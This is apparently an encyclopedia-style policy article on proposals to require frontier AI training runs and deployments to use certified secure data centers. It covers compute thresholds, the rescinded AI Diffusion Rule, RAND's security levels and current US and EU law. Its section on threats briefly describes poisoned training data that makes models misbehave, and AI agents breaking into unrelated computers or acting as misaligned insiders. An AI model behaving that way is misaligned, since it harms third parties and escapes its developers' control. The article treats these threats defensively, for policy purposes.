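# Requiring large AI training runs and deployments to take place in certified secure facilities

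## What the requirement is and why it attaches to facilities

A facility requirement is a proposed rule for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company could train or run such a model only in a data center that an authorised assessor had inspected against a security standard and certified. The rule would apply above a set amount of computation, so it would cover only a small number of very large projects. Its supporters mainly want to prevent theft, because a trained model is a file and anyone who copies the file has the model. No government appears to run a full scheme. The closest was the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and abandoned four months later.

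### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, software runs enormous quantities of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the outputs. Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

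Model weights cost far more to produce than to copy. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the US aviation regulator approves aircraft, put the cost of training the most capable models of that year at over a hundred million dollars. A model with 100 billion weights fits on a portable drive, since it takes up several hundred gigabytes according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned and undated memo whose references suggest it was written in spring 2023.

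Training at this scale takes thousands of AI chips working on one job. The chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, so developers usually connect them with a fast network on one site, forming a cluster. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) distinguishes the cluster from the data center around it, which adds power supply, cooling, outside connections, backup systems and guards. One data center may hold several clusters, so a certificate might cover only part of a building. Inference for a popular service also needs clusters, but the work is easy to divide, so a company can run copies of one model in many data centers for as long as customers want it. A rule on deployment therefore has to cover every site that runs a copy, rather than just the few sites used for a few months of training.

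The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the job achieves, and the time it takes. Pilz and Heim estimated that a typical new data center of 2023, drawing 20 megawatts, could hold about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a job achieves 40% of that, the cluster performs about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and needs about 36 days to reach 2 × 10²⁵. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives that figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.

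The other method starts from the model. For a standard network, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Only the developer is sure to know the number of weights and tokens, but the cluster's owner can calculate the compute from the hardware without looking inside the job.

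### What a draft has to settle

The duty could fall on the developer, on the compute provider (the company that owns or operates the cluster and rents it out), or on both. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives an example of how it might be divided, in which Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centers and OpenAI would apply for permission to train a model in one of them and later for permission to deploy it. A law that bound only developers would give compute providers no reason to check what their customers were doing, while one that bound only providers would let developers use a provider outside the law's reach. Binding both is more robust, but two recent American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put obligations on model developers alone, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

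Some of the biggest developers own their clusters rather than renting them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a firm as a compute provider even if it supplies computing power mainly to itself, as Meta does. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules for providers by calling its use internal.

"Deployment" also needs a careful definition. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that died in Congress, defined it as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a company could run a finished model for its own staff indefinitely without deploying it. The weights would be just as worth stealing, so a facility requirement has to treat internal use as deployment. Once a developer posts weights on the internet, anyone can run them anywhere, and the unsigned memo calls their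 further spread "functionally unstoppable". A rule that confines a model's inference to certified facilities is therefore in effect a ban on publishing its weights, and drafters should say so openly.

The certificate could apply to a building, a separate part of one, or the organisation in charge. The memo proposes licensing the organisation. Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence certifying sufficient cybersecurity and a commitment to report large runs. A facility certificate applies to a place and covers doors, guards and staff vetting as well as software. Existing data center certificates would cover only some of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes the usual standards as a sound foundation with gaps. For example, they do not define weights, checkpoints (copies saved partway through training)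 or training runs as critical data.

Belfield would have authorities halt training runs that break the rules and sanction the developer or the data center, depending on who is at fault. He would also make access to the newest chips depend on compliance, which is probably a worse threat to a leading developer than a fine. The memo asks for criminal penalties. If a company has already trained a model in an uncertified facility, a fine does not protect the exposed weights, and an order to move them to a certified one protects only against future theft.

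### Why hardware became the point of control

AI development also depends on data and algorithms, which, unlike chips, anyone can copy at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) build on that difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that computing power suits regulation because its large-scale use is detectable, owners can deny others access to it, it can be measured, and very few companies make the chips.

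A data center is easier to detect than what goes on inside it. Pilz and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts in 2023, enough at the time to host a major training run, and thought that only a small fraction of them held large AI clusters. They also warned that an AI cluster is hard to tell from an ordinary one without knowing which chips it contains. The largest training runs are becoming easier to spot, though a run just above a threshold would stand out far less. Belfield projects that a training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

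Whoever holds the chips can easily deny others access, but renting them out makes this harder because the renter may be a stranger in another country. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks modeled on those in banking, partly to close such loopholes in export controls. Denying access to chips also does little to stop someone who already has stolen model weights, because fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a new purpose) takes so little computing power that, according to the memo, a lone individual could do it.

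Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easily measured, reported and verified. That is fair if the customer is honest, but a dishonest customer might train a model in segments that each stay below the threshold, and Heim and colleagues count making detection robust to evasion among the problems still to solve. The FLOP count is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP and some specialised models are dangerous at a small scale. Sastry and colleagues list both among the limits of their approach. Belfield defends the count because a regulator who wants to act before a model is trained has to use a proxy. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then a thief may have it.

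Chip-making has few suppliers. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Data centers have many more owners, but a facility requirement still benefits indirectly from the shortage of chip suppliers, because a government that can direct chip sales can keep chips away from uncertified sites.

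These properties explain why a rule on hardware might be enforceable, but the case for making it a security rule comes from the weights, which can be stolen as soon as they exist inside the cluster. Smith objects to rules that begin only at deployment because a competing country could steal a model trained in a poorly secured cluster before those rules apply. Chips and weights are in the same facility, so one set of inspections can cover both. The argument weakens if developers learn to train leading models on few chips or across scattered sites, and Belfield concedes the same about his own proposals.

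### The four roles of the compute provider

Governments already require some private companies to carry out checks for them. Banks must verify customers and block illicit payments, and airlines must check passengers and refuse some of them. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as similar intermediaries and distinguish four roles for them, all of which a facility requirement would involve.

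| Role | What the provider does, according to Heim and colleagues | What a facility requirement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and infrastructure, physically and digitally | A set standard and an outside assessor |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level data on customers' use of computing power | Figures showing whether a job crossed the threshold |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and the broad properties of their jobs | A check that the customer declared a large job correctly |
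| Enforcer | Restricts or refuses service to customers who break the rules | Refusal of covered work on uncertified clusters |

Security alone would protect the buildings but would not show whether the large runs took place in them. Records and checks would show this, but they could only document violations, not prevent them, unless someone also had the power to refuse a job.

How well a provider can do this depends on what it can see. It has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which Heim and colleagues think is probably enough to tell training from inference and to estimate the computing power consumed. To learn what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need the customer's code and data. To apply a facility requirement to training, the provider mostly needs to know the kind of job and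 its size. Inference is harder because a model falls under the rule based on the computation that went into training it, perhaps a year earlier in another company's building, and today's workload does not show that. The provider would have to rely on the developer's declaration or on a trustworthy record kept with the model.

The scheme is weakest where the developer and provider are the same firm or close partners, because the company then verifies itself. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is a strong reason to have independent assessors.

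### Where the idea came from

The requirement has no identifiable single author. Its components were circulating by April 2023, when Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. The paper lists, as three separate items, licences for large computing clusters, licences for developing frontier models (the most capable of their day) and security requirements that apply during training. Muehlhauser (2023) says that none of the twelve ideas is original to him.

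Two days later Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) recommended that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10²⁷ bit operations and models above 100 billion parameters (also called weights). He also wanted defence contracts to require strong cybersecurity against model theft. The same three numbers appear in the unsigned memo, which suggests a common source or at least a small circle of drafters. The memo goes further than Matheny by making adequate security a condition of holding that many chips.

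Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, came closest to this requirement in January 2024. He described licensing data centers, allowing training only in approved ones, and possibly making secure facilities a licence condition. He offered this as one arrangement among several, and his deployment licence concerned the model's release more than the building where it would run. Better-known papers of that year contain parts of the idea. Sastry and colleagues list twelve illustrative mechanisms, including a chip registry and workload monitoring, but not data center certification. *Certified Safe* makes permission to train depend on verified security measures, but the certificate goes to the model. Belfield, in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, outlines how governments might progress to approving large runs in advance, tightening security standards and auditing data centers. He measures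 security on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5, where each level should stop a more capable attacker, and he wrote that no company yet met SL3.

American agencies could not impose all this under their existing powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a regime to license hardware, the creation of models and their dissemination would almost certainly require new legislation.

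### Reporting duties, model licences and compute limits

Reporting duties are the most common substitute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required the Commerce Department to collect information on large training runs and on the measures protecting them and the resulting weights. A company with poor security could comply by reporting the measures it had. Some disclosure proposals concern matters other than security. Senator Mark Warner's data center bill of July 2026 would require large sites to disclose their water and electricity use, backup power and land use, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

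Whether a model gets a licence depends on what it can do and how its developer manages the risks. Most of the current argument in Washington is about these questions. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the administration's voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. Under the *Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, licensed assessors would review a developer's risk framework and governance. According to King & Spalding, Warner's separate Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, but no power to block the release. A developer could pass such reviews while keeping its model on badly guarded servers, and a certified facility could still hold a dangerous model. A government could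 require both a model licence and a certified facility. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licensing both developers and operators.

A limit on total compute restricts how large a training run may be, wherever it happens. Sastry and colleagues discuss one version that would physically cap the size of clusters by restricting the connections between chips. A facility requirement sets no ceiling, so a developer with a certified site may train as large a model as it can afford. In practice, the difference could shrink for a time if only a few sites are certified when the rule takes effect, because their capacity would be the limit until assessors certify more.

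## Rules that already come close

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule made the export of some model weights depend on the security of the building that would hold them, and it specified what that security had to include. Because it was an export rule, it did not apply to a developer that trained a model in the United States and kept the weights there. According to the official notice, whose opening appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials feared that advanced models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. They also expected large benefits if trustworthy companies held the models under secure conditions.

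### Which weights and which buildings

The rule added item 4E091 to the list of controlled exports. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the item covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Under the rule's text, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), this threshold could rise. A closed model was exempt if its training used less compute than would be needed to match the best published model. Someone abroad could already download the published model, so guarding a weaker one would achieve little.

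A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any other country, and officials would normally refuse one if the recipient was headquartered anywhere other than the United States or 18 partner countries. The control also applied to weights, including fine-tuned versions, that a company produced abroad on chips subject to American export law. A developer could not have avoided it by moving a training run overseas unless it also used chips that law did not cover.

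Under one exception, a company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could receive covered weights without an individual licence almost anywhere, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It had to store them in a facility that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the guidelines in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations, though the facility needed no official approval. Read literally, the exception applied the same requirements to a data center in London as to one in Brazil. Under a separate guideline, companies with approved status did not have to meet the security condition when they stored weights in partner countries. Anyone copying these clauses into a new rule would have to choose between them.

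The condition mentions only storage, but it would have covered inference too, because chips cannot run a model without a copy of its weights. Customers elsewhere could still have used the model over the internet. For training, the limits in AGORA's copy depended on the country, not on how secure the cluster was. A company with approved status could not train a covered model outside the partner countries, or for a customer headquartered outside them, without permission from BIS. It could fine-tune one there using up to 25% of the original training compute.

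The guidelines also exempted the intentional publication of weights. Commerce could allow this because it wanted to stop foreign rivals from obtaining closed models. The same exemption would defeat a facility requirement's rule on deployment, since published weights could be run outside certified facilities.

### What a compliant facility had to do

Paragraph 14 covered the building and its computer systems. A data center had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for cloud services that American agencies use, and nine more controls from NIST 800-53, the federal catalogue FedRAMP draws on. Its operator had to rate weights and secret training methods at the highest level for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Every year, an outside assessor that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High had to confirm compliance with the catalogue.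 Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or a system to detect intruders at the perimeter, with a 15-minute response time. The operator also needed mechanisms to detect tampering and procedures against the seizure of chips.

Paragraph 15 dealt with the theft of weights over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the rate of outgoing data the interface needed to do its job, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the cap would let someone extract all the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow, reviewed interface that allowed only set functions such as inference or fine-tuning.

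The six-month test is stricter than it may look. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

200 gigabytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 13 kilobytes per second

A chatbot sending 200 characters a second to each of a hundred users would exceed that, so almost every commercial service would have needed the narrow interface. Most customers already use such an interface. The rule would probably have burdened the developer's own researchers more, since their ordinary tools can copy files thousands of times faster.

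Paragraph 18 covered staff. The operator had to plan how to vet everyone with access to the building or its systems. Before letting anyone in unescorted, it had to check them against American sanctions lists and exclude people who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of Macau or an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those places needed extra vetting. The operator also had to run a programme to detect insider threats. This was important because the employment checks would not catch someone who stole weights for money or for a government not on the list.

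### How a company became a validated end user

A data center owner could also apply to become a validated end user, a recipient that BIS had vetted in advance and that could import chips without a licence for each shipment. The main attraction was access to more chips. Most countries outside the partner group had a combined limit of 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, for 2025 to 2027. That is roughly 49,000 H100s, using the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 12 million units with about 750 of the chips. Chips sent to validated end users did not count against the limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS was in effect offering companies chips in return for security, so a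 company that did not need many chips abroad had little reason to apply.

There were two types of status:

| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could hold it | Companies from the United States and partner countries | Companies from most countries |
| Where it applied | Anywhere except Macau and embargoed countries, with 180 days' notice of a new site | One country per authorisation |
| Limit on chips | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the partner group and 7% in any one country there; US companies had to keep half at home | About 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to over 300,000 in 2027 |

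The owner of the chips applied for authorisation, and if a different company operated them, that company needed its own. Other companies might own the building, guard it or manage its software. If the applicant could not vouch for everything, the Bureau of Industry and Security required it to name those companies and could also require it to obtain written assurances from them. Many rented clusters divide responsibilities in the same way, and the same approach could work for a facility requirement.

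The guidelines for validated end users imposed duties that the weights exception did not, covering foreign ownership, the shipping and disposal of chips, and a full count of the chips at each facility twice a year. BIS could inspect records on site. If a company broke the rules, BIS could revoke its status or deny it further chips.

The status had a serious gap as a security certificate, because an applicant only had to promise to follow paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 by 15 January 2026. BIS could have approved a company, and chips could have started arriving, months before any assessor had inspected the building. That may be reasonable for chips, which are no more dangerous in a badly guarded room on the first day than later. But a single theft of model weights is enough to defeat the purpose of securing them, so a facility requirement would need the certificate to be in place before the first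 covered run.

### How the rule ended

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of its provisions. The department argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It did not single out the security paragraphs, though the complaint about burdens could include them. Those paragraphs would not have taken effect for another eight months, so the rule provides a drafted standard but no evidence about what it would have cost or whether data centers could have met it.

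The announcement did not repeal the rule, and its text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still part of the Code and that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule that Congress could review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

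The formal repeal came in an interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 and expected to take effect on publication three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the rule removes, including the control on model weights, the exception that required secure storage, and validated end-user status for data centers. The rule keeps the general validated end-user programme.

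A rule about customers has taken their place. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from Macau or an embargoed country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty also applies to anyone who later holds the chips, including a data center operator that had no part in importing them. If the operator will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule therefore makes compute providers verify their customers but does not require them to protect model weights.

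WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the November rule, because the agency used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, but the bill has not become law. A facility requirement based on export law would meet the same objection, and it would be harder still to apply to clusters inside the United States, because nothing crosses a border.

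### The order on federal land

The day after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that they could lease to companies for very large AI data centers. A company that took a lease would have to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including for model weights that it developed or stored on the site. The order put security requirements for both the facility and the developer in one contract and needed no new law, but it applied only to companies that wanted the land. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, in an order on speeding up permits for data centers, before anyone could have built a site under its terms.

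### What the rules bind in December 2026

The most important current laws and bills apply mainly to developers and their models. None of those in the table below requires a company to keep a covered model in a certified facility.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Falls on | Main duty relevant to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Developer | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
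| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer | Publish and follow its own security practices |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developer | Similar to California's |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Developer, model by model | Early access for the government |
| November 2026 chip rule | Issued | Chip suppliers and data center operators | Check who uses the computing power |
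| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | Senate bill | Developer, model by model | Give the National Security Agency the weights for testing |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Developer | Plan for severe risks, report incidents, undergo outside review |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Developer | Test models, publish safety plans, undergo outside review |

The European Union comes closest to regulating the facility. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code requires developers to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It also lists protections, such as encrypting stored weights and commissioning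 independent security reviews, but developers may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The security duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Like the Diffusion Rule, the code exempts models weaker than one already available for download.

These obligations all fall on the developer. A developer that rents a cluster has to obtain good locks, guards and staff vetting through its contract with the compute provider, and no public authority certifies the result. A facility requirement would put a duty directly on the provider and give every customer the same evidence about the site. But the European approach makes one company responsible for the weights wherever they go, which avoids disputes over whether the developer or the provider was at fault.

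California's law requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights against theft or alteration and to follow what it has published. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with modest defences could comply if it described them honestly. New York originally drafted stronger wording but amended its law to follow California's closely. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) groups it with the other two among the state laws that federal legislation on building AI models would displace, which suggests that it also regulates developers.

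Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is voluntary for companies. Agencies use a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access for 30 days before release. The order does not require clearance, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on frontier model safety with Trump on 29 September, while efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

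### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government once used mandatory powers against particular models. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was concerned that users could bypass the models' safety features. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off everyone. On 26 June it restored Mythos 5 to more than a hundred approved American organisations and agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the restrictions, except that Mythos remained limited for organisations outside the United States. This chronology comes from Slaughter and May, who call the measure an export control directive.

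Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it needs an export licence, and as the first use of export controls on model weights themselves. The law firm's account supports the existence of the directive but describes limits on who could use the models, not a control on copies of the weights. The claim that it was the first may also be too strong, since the Diffusion Rule had already added a control on weights to the regulations, even if nobody enforced it.

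The directive restricted who could use the models. Anthropic could have run both in any data center in the country, however poorly secured, without breaching the terms that Slaughter and May describe. The directive does show that the government can restrict a deployed model very quickly under existing powers, and that a restriction can shut out far more people than intended when the company cannot tell customers apart.

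### Bills in Congress

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency early access to covered models, including their weights and the software needed to run them. Developers that refused access would face a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding advises developers to prepare to transfer the weights and software securely. Because the bill would create another copy of each model, lawmakers who passed a facility requirement alongside it would have to decide whether the agency's own computers needed a certificate.

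Warner's companion bill on data centers, S.5054, attaches duties to buildings, though for environmental reasons. Its disclosure duties would start at 25 megawatts. AI data centers would also lose a tax break unless they obtained a green-building certificate or met an equivalent standard. This resembles a requirement to certify facilities, except that the penalty is a lost tax break rather than a ban. The disclosure duties could conflict with security, because they would make public details such as backup power and stored fuel that might help an attacker. King & Spalding note that the bill counts a site as an AI data center if at least 20% of it is used for AI, but does not define how to measure that share. A certificate for part of a building would need a better definition.

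A new under secretary of commerce would license the FRONTIER Act's outside assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's strongest power is an emergency order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Covering internal use closes a gap in earlier bills. But the order requires an imminent risk, and a developer's poor security might never qualify without a known intruder.

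Anthropic's draft bill would be narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind it covers developers of very large models that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stolen weights could lead to a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but the thief would probably already have the weights by the time the government could show that the harm was close.

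Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were also drafting a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe releases, but had not published a text. Mills says that the American AI Security Act was introduced on 18 September and contains mandatory requirements, which is not enough information to tell whether it regulates facilities, developers or models.

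The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, while Trump remains president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors. The reported changes do not include a standard for data centers. Before the new Congress meets, members of both parties are trying to use the annual defense bill to limit chip exports, including through a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

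## Deciding what a facility must withstand

Under the European code of practice, each developer states which attackers its security should stop. A facility requirement has to specify the attackers in the rule itself, since otherwise two sites could hold the same certificate while guarding against very different threats. The choice also affects how the building is constructed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, starts from the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. According to the draft, how much of those rules a data center needs depends on whether the owner wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research ideas and harmful actions by the AI itself.

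### Four dangers

Secure facilities are best suited to preventing theft of a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers only this threat. A thief who has the weights needs only the design of the network, which the file itself may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running a model like GPT-4 costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Because the file is large and most staff can do their jobs without being able to copy it, the owner can keep few copies and monitor the points where data could leave. None of this helps if a copy exists elsewhere. Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk given in May, that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. A facility requirement would have to forbid this as well as set a standard for the data center.

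An attacker can sabotage a project without taking anything out of the building, by damaging equipment to delay a training run, altering a checkpoint, or planting material in the training data that makes the finished model misbehave. A secure site can keep intruders away from the machines and checkpoints, but it cannot guarantee clean data, because most training data comes from outside. Thiergart and colleagues would hold incoming data in a separate area until software and people had screened it, but they acknowledge that no current method reliably catches what a sophisticated attacker has planted. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting once AI systems do much of AI research, because a setback of a few weeks might then decide which country leads. That is speculative, but it would be a reason to secure facilities even if a rival's models were just as good. RAND's 2024 study left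 out data poisoning and other attacks on a model's integrity, so a certificate based on its security levels would offer little assurance against sabotage, although many of the same measures would help.

An insider can copy a model or use it for something forbidden, such as planning a cyberattack. Facility security can make copying much harder. Misuse is more difficult to stop, because the insider has permission to be there and the computer records what looks like ordinary work. Someone has to read the requests to recognise misuse, and a compute provider usually cannot see them. Misuse can also happen off site. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor, so the group did not need to enter a data center or take the weights.

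AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by running code and operating other software. During training or testing, an agent may break into computers that have nothing to do with its task. Most security standards assume an attacker trying to get in from outside, but an agent starts inside with legitimate access, and its victim may be another company. The facility can restrict or remove the agent's outgoing connections, but it cannot correct the agent's behaviour or cut off a commercial product that needs the internet to be useful. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a new kind of insider. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

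### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines one security level for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who tries the same known attack on thousands of companies |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for a poorly defended target |
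| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled senior researcher |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading cyber power that makes this one model a top priority |

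SL3 covers both criminal gangs and insiders because RAND thinks stopping either takes a similar investment, though the measures differ. RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign. A company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use intelligence services against it.

The claims become weaker towards the top of the scale. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its class. An SL4 system is also meant to stop only most operations in its class, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these a year. If a site would stop 95% of them and ten different operations target it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A legislator who hears that a facility is secure against intelligence agencies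 may assume much better odds.

The levels come from expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion says 31), of whom 14 worked for leading AI companies. They listed 38 routes to the weights, ranging from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of operation was to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company. The researchers then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. For example, eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one stronger class, so their countermeasures appear only at SL4 or SL5. The researchers adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation.

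The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND did not test the levels by attacking sites built to them, and it warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A drafter can use the attacker classes with some confidence, but the lists would need considerable work before an assessor could certify a facility against them.

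RAND did not grade individual companies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none yet met SL3. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. These estimates suggest slow improvement, but none is based on a published inspection, and each may have used a different test. The best companies could probably meet a rule requiring SL3, but most of them would probably be unprepared for one requiring SL4.

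In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and doubted that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. Since then two groups have tried to work out what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues want leading laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Their first draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. It calls for disconnecting the whole network from the outside world and keeping the weights in a further isolated area.

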